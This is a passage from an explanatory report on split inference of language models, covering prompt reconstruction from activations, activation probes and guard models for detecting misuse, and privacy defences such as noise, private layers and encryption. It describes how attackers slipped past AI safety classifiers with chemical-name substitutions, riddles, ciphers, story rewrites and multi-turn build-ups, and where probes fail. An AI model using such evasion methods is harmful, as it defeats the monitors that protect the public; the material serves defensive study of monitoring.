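### When the cloud lacks the device's weights

ActInv and SipIt both run the device's layers, so they need those layers' weights. Cunningham assumed that the host in his three-part split had neither the embedding table nor the weights of the user's layers.

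He trained a small neural network to guess each token from its row of activations. With two layers on the user's side before the split, it got 58.8 per cent of tokens right. With four layers it got 44.3 per cent, with six 44.8 per cent and with eight 34.8 per cent. Always guessing common tokens would be right only 3 to 5 per cent of the time. He had only about 1,100 examples, a fifth of which he kept for testing, and the results varied by about 10 per cent from run to run. The small rise between four and six layers is well within that variation, but the drop from two to eight is probably real.

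Cunningham describes these results as a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. His network processed each token separately, so it couldn't use context, such as "hospital" being more likely than "hopscotch" after "attack on a". More training examples would also improve recovery. But a real host would need to obtain activations paired with the text that produced them. If the system has other users, the host could sign up as one and send its own text.

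The host in Cunningham's set-up wouldn't even need to train a network, because anyone can download the weights of Mistral 7B. He acknowledges this and says that users would have to fine-tune (train further) the layers on their side so that these differ from the published version.

Fine-tuning protects against some reconstruction methods more than others. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder on activations from the published layers, then used it on activations from layers that a customer had fine-tuned. They found that the decoder still recovered much of the text because the fine-tuned layers remained close to the published ones.

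Methods that search for matching activations seem to depend more on exact weights. Dong and colleagues tested their search method on a medical version of Llama 3 without access to its weights, after training an ordinary Llama 3 to imitate it. On mental-health prompts, its F1 score was at most 43 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for ordinary Llama 3 with its exact weights. They did better with a decoder trained to translate activations into English. The decoder does not need the model's weights, only the activations for texts that the attacker has chosen. On short prompts similar to its training data, its F1 score was 97 per cent.

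A host renting out hardware may therefore recover between a third and nearly all of a prompt, depending on what it can learn about the device's layers. A provider that made those layers already has the exact weights, unless the user has changed them.

### The case that splitting does protect the text

*Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, by Yao and Li, reaches the opposite conclusion from Fan and Wang. It studies split learning, in which a customer fine-tunes a model on private text and the device's layers change at every step. In the experiments, the server had the published weights of those layers but none of the later changes. It tried to recover both the text and the changed weights by adjusting its guess at each in turn.

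At the first training step, before any weights had changed, the server recovered 82.6 per cent of tokens from GPT-2 when one layer ran on the device. It recovered between 12 and 44 per cent from five larger models. It recovered less than 3 per cent from every model at the second step. Yao and Li conclude that split learning can keep the text private, and suggest that customers use public text for the first step.

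Much of this protection comes from conditions that exist only in training. The most important may be dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers inside the model to zero, so the same text gives different activations each time. When Yao and Li turned dropout off, the server recovered more than 80 per cent of tokens from GPT-2 at the second step and more than 50 per cent from a larger model called OPT. When a model is answering users, dropout is off and its weights don't change, so a provider with a copy of the device's layers can reproduce the device's calculation.

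These differences don't explain the poor results on larger models at the first step, because the server knew the weights at that point and turning off dropout made little difference. The search method probably caused them. Yao and Li's method also adjusted the weights, even though they were already correct. It measured distance by squared error, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable than comparing angles, and it took much larger search steps than their method did. Yao and Li suggest that the length of their texts, up to 1,024 tokens, made recovery harder, but Dong and colleagues recovered most of a prompt four times as long.

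Yao and Li also argue that different inputs can lead to the same activations. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem because they count any table of numbers that could be fed into the first layer as an input, and some of those tables may well produce identical activations. The theorem covers only the tiny fraction of tables made from the embeddings of real tokens.

Even for training, their conclusion is disputed. They left out trained decoders because they thought a server would need text similar to the customer's private data, but Chen and colleagues found that a decoder trained on one kind of text also worked on another. In training, the server also receives a second stream of information, the corrections that the device sends back. Chen and colleagues used both streams together, which recovers private text much more accurately than either alone, according to *A Survey on Split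 Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Using inversion to look for misuse

Inversion could give a provider's investigators the text they need to understand a flagged request. The main obstacle is the time it takes, and Fan and Wang give conflicting figures for it. Their comparison of methods lists 7.2 minutes per prompt for ActInv on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using one consumer graphics card. Elsewhere they estimate that a 100-token prompt would take about 20 seconds for 1,000 rounds of adjustment and 40 seconds for 2,000.

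The shorter times look like an arithmetic mistake. Fan and Wang base them on a measurement of 0.2012 seconds per token for every 100 rounds. At that rate, 100 tokens would take about 200 seconds for 1,000 rounds and 400 seconds for 2,000, ten times what they state. Four hundred seconds is nearly 7 minutes, close to the figure in the comparison, although the prompts there were shorter on average. Fan and Wang don't say which model they used for the measurement, and a smaller one might explain the rest of the difference.

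ActInv is slow because it repeats the device's work over two thousand rounds. Each round runs the device's five layers forwards and then works backwards through them to find the next adjustment, which together typically take about three times as much computation as running the layers forwards once. The total is equivalent to some 30,000 forward passes through a single layer for each token. Processing the prompt normally takes only a few dozen such passes per token in a model with a few dozen layers, so inversion takes several hundred times as much computation.

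One graphics card takes 7.2 minutes to invert a prompt, so it can invert 200 a day. A service that receives a million prompts a day would need 5,000 cards to invert them all. Cunningham rented a card of the same model for 59 cents an hour. At that price, inverting each prompt would cost about 7 cents, or about $71,000 for the whole day's traffic. If a cheaper check flagged one prompt in a thousand, five cards could invert the flagged prompts for about $71 a day. Fan and Wang found that most of the text was recognisable after 1,000 rounds, so a provider could roughly halve these costs by stopping there.

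The check that uses less compute could be a text classifier run on the answer, or a probe run directly on the activations. The provider would also have to keep the activations until it had decided which prompts to invert.

Inversion is also too slow to block a response. It takes seven minutes, while Cunningham's split system produces a 300-token answer in 36 seconds, so a user who asked for ransomware would have the program several minutes before the provider could read the request. That delay doesn't matter in an investigation, when someone reviews the account the day after an alarm.

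The provider can check the recovered text before acting on it by running it through its own copy of the device's layers and comparing the result with the activations it received. If every row matches to within rounding error, the text is almost certainly right. Otherwise, the first mismatched row shows the position of the first wrong token, and the provider can try other tokens there, as SipIt does. An investigator would want this check before closing an account or calling the police, since even a readable reconstruction can contain wrong words.

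The check and the search both assume that the device ran the provider's layers correctly. If a user modifies the app to send something other than their output, the provider may find no matching text. It would then know that the app was behaving oddly, but not what the user had asked for.

A trained decoder would need much less computation per prompt than ActInv, because it produces the text directly instead of searching for it. A provider might therefore be able to run one on all its traffic. It could make as many training examples as it needed by running its own text through its copy of the device's layers. But decoders do badly on text unlike their training data. Dong and colleagues trained one on general requests, and it couldn't produce meaningful text from the activations of programming questions. A provider that wanted to catch requests for malware would have to train its decoder on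 plenty of code. It could then use ActInv or SipIt to get the exact wording of any prompt flagged from the decoder's output.

In a three-part split, a provider with the whole model can also recover the answer, probably with far less computation than recovering the prompt takes. It already computes the activations that it returns to the device, so it can run its own copy of the last layers on them and get the same next-token scores as the device. If the app always picks the highest-scoring token, the provider has the answer. If the app picks at random, the provider can check the most likely tokens against the next row that the device sends, and should usually find the right one within a few attempts. This follows from the way the models work, but nobody appears to have tried it on a running system. If it works, keeping the last layers on the device would hide the answer from a host without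 their weights, but not from the company that made the model.

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states, another name for activations, "the prompt in disguise". They argue that a company that stores or transmits them should have the same data-protection duties as one that handles the text itself. A provider with the weights of the device's layers can't truthfully tell its customers or the police that it is unable to read users' prompts. If it doesn't read them, it has either chosen not to use the computing time or promised its customers that it won't.

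## Classifiers that read activations and outputs

If inverting every prompt takes too much compute, a provider could use a probe to pick out the suspicious ones. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations rather than the text. Those activations reflect what a request is asking for, so a probe can learn which patterns tend to go with harmful requests. Google already runs probes on Gemini, and Anthropic has tested one on Claude's live traffic. Both companies built their probes to save money on ordinary cloud models, but the probes are also useful for split models.

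### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a token's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant, the score is

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns a large negative total into a score near 0, a total of zero into 0.5, and a large positive total into a score near 1. A probe on one layer of Mistral 7B would have 4,096 weights and one constant.

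To train the classifier, engineers collect requests that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and record the activations. They then adjust w and b in small steps, leaving the language model unchanged, until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

Suppose, for example, that a toy model has three numbers per token, and that training has produced the weights w = (2, −1, 1) and the constant b = −2.

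| Token | Activations | w · h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | (0.5, 1.0, 0.0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| hospital | (1.0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 |
| ransomware | (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.95 |

The probe still has to combine these totals into one score for the request. It could average them, which gives 0.33 and a score of 0.58. But then anyone could hide a request by putting it in a long document. If the user also pastes in 97 harmless tokens with a total of −4 each, the average drops to −3.87 and the score to 0.02.

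A running average avoids this. Each new token's score counts for half and the previous running average for the other half, so the example gives 0.06, 0.28 and 0.62. The probe keeps the highest average it reaches, so 97 harmless tokens afterwards can't lower it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used this method with the same weighting.

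However, the running average has many chances to spike by accident in a long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on near-maximum-length prompts, many hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The plain average missed 99 per cent of the attacks in them. The running average missed under 2 per cent but raised false alarms on almost 14 per cent of the harmless prompts.

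### Thresholds and rare misuse

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the toy probe would flag the ransomware request using the running average. At 0.7, it would miss the request but also flag fewer innocent people. Every detector with an adjustable threshold has this trade-off, and because misuse is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

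Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service gets a million requests a day and 100 of them are misuse. If a fraction p of requests are misuse, the share of alarms that are correct is

caught × p / (caught × p + false × (1 − p)),

where "caught" is the fraction of misuse that sets off an alarm and "false" is the fraction of harmless requests that do.

| Detector | Misuse flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are correct |
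|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 70%, false alarms on 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| First detector, then a second that keeps 90% of its correct alarms and 2% of its false ones | 81 | 200 | 29% |

Many academic detectors are tuned to a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Here, that rate would mean that more than 99 out of 100 flagged users had done nothing wrong. A provider could accept that if an alarm only led to another automatic check, but it couldn't refuse all the flagged requests or send them all to human reviewers.

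When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave less weight to false alarms on harmless questions about computer security than to missed attacks, because such questions make up little of the traffic and occasional mistakes on them seemed acceptable.

The usual solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to screen everything with a detector that uses little compute, then have a slower, more accurate one examine whatever it flags. The second detector is usually a language model that reads the text, but in a split system the provider doesn't have all of the text.

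### How probes compare with separate classifiers

The usual alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Guard models work well but cost a lot to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's guard models, reported that they added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model they guarded.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for detection by reusing work the main model had already done. They trained their detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. The test attacks included 2,500 prompts from people who had been trying to break Anthropic's earlier defences. Linear probes with the running average performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model, and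 they needed almost no extra computation. Probes that used the plain average did worse than even the smallest separate classifier.

They also tried copying the model's final layer and retraining the copy to label prompts as harmful or not. The copy starts from activations the earlier layers have already produced, so it adds only about one layer's worth of computation. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers made no clear difference.

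None of the attackers in that study knew about the probes or tried to defeat them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did test a probe against such attempts, in a system that now guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads activations from every layer throughout the conversation, including while Claude is writing its answer. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm. When the probe's score is high enough, a guard model made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the guard model.

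In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the guard model, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to have a guard model read everything. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. None found a technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

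The probe and the guard model worked better together than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. For example, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces many such errors to a few technical words with very high scores. The researchers trained a probe to look for several suspicious stretches of text instead of one. With the threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, it caught about 36 per cent more harmful exchanges than earlier probes of the same kind.

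They also compared the probe with a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, using a measure that emphasises low false-alarm rates. The two scored almost the same on biology (82.2 against 82.4 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B). The probe scored much higher on chemistry but lower on a general set of high-stakes conversations. It still gave too many false alarms in long professional discussions full of specialist terms.

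Google's results show more clearly where probes fall short. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on activations from one middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts as text.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
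| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On the paper's overall weighted measure, Flash had an error of 2.04 per cent and the probe 2.64. According to the paper's text, one variant of the probe beat all the language models, but the results table gives that variant an error of 2.50 per cent, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When Flash handled the 8 per cent of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than either achieved alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

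The probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash did when the harmful purpose emerged gradually or was disguised as a story. Adding a model that reads the text helps most in these cases, so a provider that has only activations would miss attacks that such a model could catch.

Academic benchmarks often make probes look better than this. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports an F1 score of 99 per cent on one set of prompts, after leaving out those written to evade detection. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful requests caught.) On two other sets, the score was 83 to 84 per cent. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 90 per cent of the time on data like their training data and 65 per cent on other data.

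### Which layers carry the signal

If harmful requests were easiest to recognise in the first few layers, moving those layers to the device would take away the provider's best place for a probe.

The evidence suggests that early layers carry some information about whether a prompt is harmful, but later layers carry more. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured how strongly each layer of Llama 3.1 8B separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. For harmful prompts, the signal was close to zero until about the eighth of 32 layers, then rose steadily. Jailbreaks tended to become recognisable around layer 7, and prompts involving social stereotypes around layer 19. *NeuroBreak* (2025) found that probes were 76 per cent accurate in early layers and up to 93 per cent accurate in later ones.

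After that point, the layers with the clearest signal differ between models. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) presents MLPM, a detector that learns which layers to use. For each layer, MLPM stores the average last-token activations of safe prompts and of harmful prompts. It measures how far a new prompt is from each average, adjusting for how much each activation value normally varies. It then combines the results from the layers, and a penalty during training removes layers that add little.

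MLPM relied mostly on the middle layers of Mistral and the final layers of OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Using a selection of layers worked better than using any single layer or all of them. On OLMo2, MLPM averaged an F1 score of 90.2 per cent over eight sets of prompts, against 88.9 for WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison. MLPM raised false alarms on about 1 per cent of harmless prompts. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that middle layers usually beat the final one in several small models.

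A two-part split with one to five layers on the device therefore leaves the most informative layers in the cloud. Even Cunningham's three-part split of Mistral 7B keeps the middle 28 layers, where MLPM found most of that model's safety information, on the rented card. A three-part split of OLMo2 would be less convenient for the provider, which would have to run its own copy of the last layers.

Losing the first layers may still make detection somewhat worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got their best results from a probe that read every layer, and it did worse with fewer, but they didn't test leaving out only the first few. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector also uses the change in the signal between the first layer and the last, so a provider would have to retrain it on the layers that run in the cloud. The loss is probably small, because the signal in those early layers is close to zero.

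### Judging an answer without the request

*FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on hiding prompts cryptographically, suggests checking outputs as a partial substitute for reading requests. A two-part split allows this check, but Anthropic's experience shows how an attacker can get around it.

The company's earlier system had two guard models, one that read the prompt and one that read only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who told Claude to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones, so that the answer seemed to discuss food flavourings. Others used riddles. In the paper's example, a user asks how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the answer uses the same poetic terms to give instructions for making hydrochloric acid. A classifier can work out the meaning if it also has the riddle, but the answer alone looks like poetry.

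Some disguises don't depend on the prompt. For example, a classifier can recognise text in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, without knowing who asked for it. Disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised output cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent, although neither used a disguise that depended on the prompt.

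Anthropic then replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system, or 0.0187 per thousand. They found 2 in 226,000 attempts against the new one, or 0.0088 per thousand, about half the old rate.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The two systems also protected different models (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4), and the new classifier was larger than the previous one that read the answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model makes little difference.

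The comparison may also understate the problem for a split system. Anthropic's old system read both the prompt and the answer, but separately. A provider running a two-part split would have only the classifier that reads the answer, and the study didn't test that classifier alone.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. A classifier that reads only the answer may flag an explanation of how a poison works, even if the question shows that it came from a student revising for a toxicology exam. The old system refused 0.073 per cent of real requests, and the new one refused 0.038 per cent.

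A probe in the cloud avoids part of this problem. As the model generates each token of its answer, attention in the cloud's layers uses the results those layers cached for the prompt. The activations for the answer therefore carry information about the request, even though the cloud never had its text. The probe in Anthropic's current system already reads activations during the answer and assesses the exchange as a whole. If it worked equally well on a split model, it could detect that the "food flavourings" in an answer stood for something else.

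A probe could detect misuse in a disguised request only if the model understood the disguise. He and colleagues wrote requests in five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read, and their probes did little better than chance. After they fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probes, without retraining, worked almost as well as on plain text. An attacker gains little from a cipher the model can't read, because the model can't answer the request.

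### Which detectors work in a split system

There are no published tests on split-inference traffic, so the table's entries are inferences from the detectors' designs, on the assumption that the provider has a copy of the whole model.

| Detector | What it reads | Two-part split | Three-part split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the cloud's layers | Activations | Should work | Should work, without the last layers unless the provider runs its copy |
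| Retrained final layers | Activations from a late layer | Should work, with some changes | Should work with the provider's copy, with the same changes |
| Output classifier | Answer text | Works | Has no text unless the provider reconstructs the answer |
| Guard model for prompts | Prompt text | Fails unless the provider inverts the activations | Fails unless the provider inverts the activations |
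| Guard model for whole exchanges | Prompt and answer text | Has only the answer unless the provider inverts the prompt | Has neither unless the provider reconstructs both |

Running a model's first layers on a phone and the rest in a data centre gives the same result as running them all in the data centre, provided the phone runs its layers faithfully. A probe on layer 15 would then receive the same activations either way, so there is no obvious reason why it should perform differently.

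Real systems introduce small differences in the activations. The phone's chip may round numbers differently, the app may use a compressed version of the layers to save memory, or a system such as *RAC* may compress the activations in transit. Models can still answer questions accurately after *RAC*'s compression, so a probe on the later layers should still work. The provider could also train its probe on activations from the compressed system, because it can run both halves itself on any text. In He and colleagues' cipher experiment, the probes still worked after fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which is mildly encouraging for a provider whose customers adjust the device's layers.

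A change in the traffic could affect a classifier's accuracy more than any change in the activations it reads. Hospitals, law firms and defence contractors are among the most likely customers for a split model, and their legitimate requests contain a lot of medical, criminal and military vocabulary. The Gemini probe's false-alarm rate was about ten times as high on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding requests. A threshold that works for the general public might flag far too many of a hospital's prompts, and the provider would find it hard to tell that the alarms were false without seeing the text.

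Timing is less of a problem. The activations for the whole prompt reach the cloud before it produces the first token, so a probe can classify the prompt before the user receives any output. The probe also adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small guard model. If the device guesses several tokens ahead, the provider would have to discard the probe's scores for the wrong guesses.

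The second stage is harder to replace because the guard model in Anthropic's system needs the text of the 5.5 per cent of exchanges that the probe passes on. A service with a million prompts a day would have to reconstruct 55,000 of them from their activations, which would cost roughly $3,900 a day at about 7 cents each. The provider could afford that, but the text would arrive too late for the guard model to stop the answer.

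Retrained final layers could take over as the second stage, because they start from activations instead of text. In Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' tests, they were considerably more accurate than a linear probe. However, the version they tested added a question after each prompt, asking whether it sought dangerous biological information, and the retrained layer completed it with "harmful" or "not". In a split system, the question's tokens would have to pass through the device's layers, as the tokens of the model's answer do. Either the app would have to add the question, or the provider would have to retrain the layer to work without it, for example by reading the prompt's last token, as MLPM does.

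With a two-part split, the provider could also send the answers to flagged requests immediately to a guard model and average the guard model's score with the probe's. This would be close to Anthropic's current arrangement, except that the guard model would receive only the answers, not the user's side of the conversation. With a three-part split, the provider would have only the probe and the retrained layers until it had reconstructed some text.

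## Hiding the input more thoroughly: noise, private layers and encryption

A provider with a copy of the device's layers can reconstruct most prompts, and it can run probes on the activations without reconstructing the prompt. Users who want more privacy can have the device distort the activations before sending them, run layers that the provider has no copy of, or encrypt the prompt. Distortion and private layers make the text harder to recover. But the activations must still contain enough information about the request for the model to give a useful answer, and a detector can usually use some of that information. Encryption can prevent the provider from reading both the text and the activations, but it makes a language model hundreds of times more expensive to run.

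### Noise and missing values

The simplest distortion is to add a random number to every activation. Fan and Wang tried this on the output of the device's last layer, drawing the noise from a bell curve at five strengths between 0.0001 and 1. They measured privacy by how well their ActInv method could reconstruct the prompt. To measure usefulness, they had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style.

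On general questions to the smallest Qwen3 model, noise of 0.1 barely hindered ActInv, whose precision was still 94.5 per cent, but it lowered the average grade of the answers to 2.64, from 3.16 with the weakest noise. Noise of 1 cut precision to 3.6 per cent, but also cut the grade to 0.54. In one example, a user asked why some people enjoy horror films, and the model replied about the value of an investment. With the smallest Falcon3 model, noise of 1 also ruined the answers, yet ActInv's precision was still 79 per cent, so the user would have lost the answer without gaining much privacy.

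Sparsification instead deletes information by setting the activations closest to zero to exactly zero. The device sends the rest unchanged. Fan and Wang found that this also damaged the answers well before it hid the prompt, so they designed PriPert, which chooses its changes more carefully.

PriPert relies on the fact that some changes to the activations throw off a reconstruction much more than others of the same size. It looks for

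δ = arg max ‖Δ‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ μ,

where δ is the change to the activations, Δ is the resulting error in the reconstructed embeddings and μ is a limit on the size of the change. The limit is there to protect the answer. The device doesn't have the provider's layers, so it can't measure the effect on the answer directly and simply keeps the change small. It estimates Δ from the gradients of its own layers. In the version that worked best, PriPert uses this estimate to decide which activations to set to zero.

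The table compares the two ways of choosing which values to remove, again for the smallest Qwen3 model on general questions.

| Values set to zero | ActInv's precision, ordinary sparsification | Answer grade | ActInv's precision, PriPert | Answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 3.13 | 88.6% | 3.22 |
| 30% | 99.4% | 2.77 | 59.9% | 3.11 |
| 50% | 92.9% | 2.36 | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| 70% | 69.6% | 1.84 | 18.0% | 2.63 |
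| 90% | 27.8% | 1.62 | 3.5% | 2.34 |

PriPert was better on both counts at every level, but the results for other models are less impressive. With half the values removed, ActInv's precision on the smallest Falcon3 model was 58.5 per cent and the answers' average grade was only 1.19. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, precision was 47.8 per cent and the average grade for accuracy and completeness was 2.73, down from 3.75 with a tenth of the values removed. PriPert also took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, about four times as long as the simpler methods, and would presumably take longer on a phone.

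Medical questions were harder to hide than general ones. Fan and Wang attribute this to specialist terms, whose embeddings lie far from those of other tokens and so need more distortion to be confused with them. The names of nerve agents or types of malware may be equally distinctive. If so, even a garbled reconstruction could contain the words most useful to an investigator.

PriPert may also work less well against a provider that adapts to it. ActInv only partly ignores the zeroed values, although Fan and Wang argue that it already ignores them because it compares the angle between two lists of numbers. A zero adds nothing to the product of the two lists, but the matching value in ActInv's guess still counts towards the length of that guess. The search therefore favours prompts whose activations are small in the same places.

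A provider could compare only the nonzero values, which are exact, so the true prompt would match them to within rounding error. In a model the size of Mistral 7B, removing 90 per cent of the values would still leave about 400 numbers to identify each token. Fan and Wang prove that PriPert forces a minimum error on anyone who inverts the distorted activations, but the proof assumes that the attacker tries to match all of them, including the zeros. They also tested PriPert with half the values removed against the methods of Luo, Dong and Qu and their colleagues, which recovered between 2 and 46 per cent of the text. A search that tries one token at a time, as SipIt does, and skips the zeros might do much better.

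Noise affects a probe less than it affects a reconstruction, because the probe needs only one verdict and not the exact words. The toy probe from the discussion of classifiers had the weights (2, −1, 1) and gave "ransomware" a total of 3, or a score of 0.95. If the noise in each activation has a typical size of s, the noise in the total has a typical size of

s × √(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.4s.

With s = 0.1, the score would usually stay between 0.94 and 0.96. With s = 1, it could easily drop to 0.63, while the score for the harmless word "write" could rise from 0.12 to 0.61. The probe would then no longer be reliable on single tokens, though averaging over several tokens would cancel some of the noise. These figures are only illustrative, because a real probe would read later layers, which also transform the noise. If the provider's own app adds the noise, the provider can also train its probe on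 noisy examples.

### Layers that the provider doesn't have

ActInv needs a copy of the device's layers, so a customer can frustrate it by changing those layers and keeping the new weights private. Li and colleagues do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a table of original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. A and B, which stay on the device, together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W₀.

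Without A and B, the provider can't reproduce the device's calculation. When the provider runs even the correct prompt through the original layers, the activations differ slightly from the device's, so a search may settle on the wrong text. The provider also can't check a reconstruction, since no prompt will match exactly. Li and colleagues describe the private weights as a practical obstacle, not a formal guarantee. That caution seems right, because Chen and colleagues' decoder, trained on published layers, still recovered much of the text when the layers had been fine-tuned.

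The customer can't change the layers freely, either. The provider's layers were trained on the original activations and will give worse answers if the device sends something very different. A probe on the later layers should therefore still mostly work after small changes, but larger ones could defeat it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the customised layers swapped the first two numbers in the toy model. The activations for "ransomware" would change from (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 2.0, 1.5). The probe's total would drop from 3 to −1.5, lowering its score from 0.95 to 0.18, even though the activations would contain the same information.

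The provider would then have to retrain the probe on labelled examples from the customised layers. It can't make these by running its own prompts, as it did for the original probe, because it has no copy of the customised layers. It could ask the customer to run a set of prompts and send back the activations. But with enough pairs of text and activations, the provider could also train a decoder, and the customer would lose the privacy the private layers provided.

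In a two-part split, the provider has the answers as text, so it could get labels without asking for them. It could run an ordinary classifier on each answer and use the result to label the activations that produced it. The retrained probe would probably share some of the classifier's weaknesses, such as missing disguised instructions for making a chemical. The same approach could work in Li and colleagues' system, because their device sends each chosen token to the cloud.

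The device also specifies how much of the cached conversation the cloud may use at each step. The provider agrees to follow this instruction, but the cached entries stay on its servers, so if it ignored the instruction it could still run a probe on them.

### Why a useful answer gives the request away

Information theory explains why it is hard to hide a harmful request from the provider and still get a harmful answer. Let H be whether the request is harmful, Z everything the cloud receives, and Y the answer. The mutual information I(H; Z) measures, in bits, how much Z reduces the uncertainty about H. It is zero if Z reveals nothing about H, and one bit if half of all requests are harmful and Z always reveals which ones.

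If the model computes the answer only from what the cloud receives, then

I(H; Z) ≥ I(H; Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about H but can't create any. This still holds when the processing includes random choices, such as sampling the next token, as long as they are unrelated to H.

Suppose a classifier that reads answers catches 90 per cent of misuse and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless requests. Anyone who has Z and the rest of the model can compute the answer and run the same classifier on it, so a detector that starts from Z can do at least as well.

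The device therefore can't use noise to remove the signs of harm from the activations while keeping them in the answer. In Fan and Wang's example, PriPert removed 90 per cent of the values from the question about horror films. ActInv's reconstruction was gibberish, but the model replied that some people enjoy being scared by horror films or roller coasters and others avoid it, a reply that almost restates the question.

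On the general questions, the same setting left relevance at 3.14 out of 4, but accuracy fell to 1.84 and completeness to 0.96. If the same held for malware requests, an attacker would get an unreliable, incomplete program, and the provider could still recognise the subject.

The inequality guarantees that the information is present, but not that a particular classifier can find it. The toy probe failed to detect "ransomware" after the customised layers swapped two numbers, even though no information had been lost. The guarantee is also weak when the answer reveals little. If the model replies only "yes, but test the second step first", the inequality guarantees almost nothing about the activations, even though they may contain an entire attack plan.

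A more serious exception arises when the device uses a secret to produce the final answer. Suppose H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The device tosses a coin and keeps the result, K (also 1 or 0), secret. It sends the cloud Z, which is 1 if H and K differ and 0 if they are the same. Z is 1 half the time whatever the request, so it gives the cloud no information about H, or I(H; Z) = 0. The device knows K, so it can recover H exactly from Z.

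PRISM, the routing system, does something similar on a small scale. It replaces names with random substitutes, and the record of which name each one stands for stays on the device. A stalker could use it to hide a victim's name, although the cloud provider might still detect a request for help following someone. Encryption goes further by keeping the data secret from the provider throughout the computation.

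### Computing on numbers that the server can't read

Ordinary encryption protects data as it crosses the network. Li and colleagues encrypt their activations this way, but the cloud has to decrypt them before it can run its layers. With homomorphic encryption, the device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted data without decrypting it, and the device decrypts the answer. The server can run every layer, so the model doesn't need to be split.

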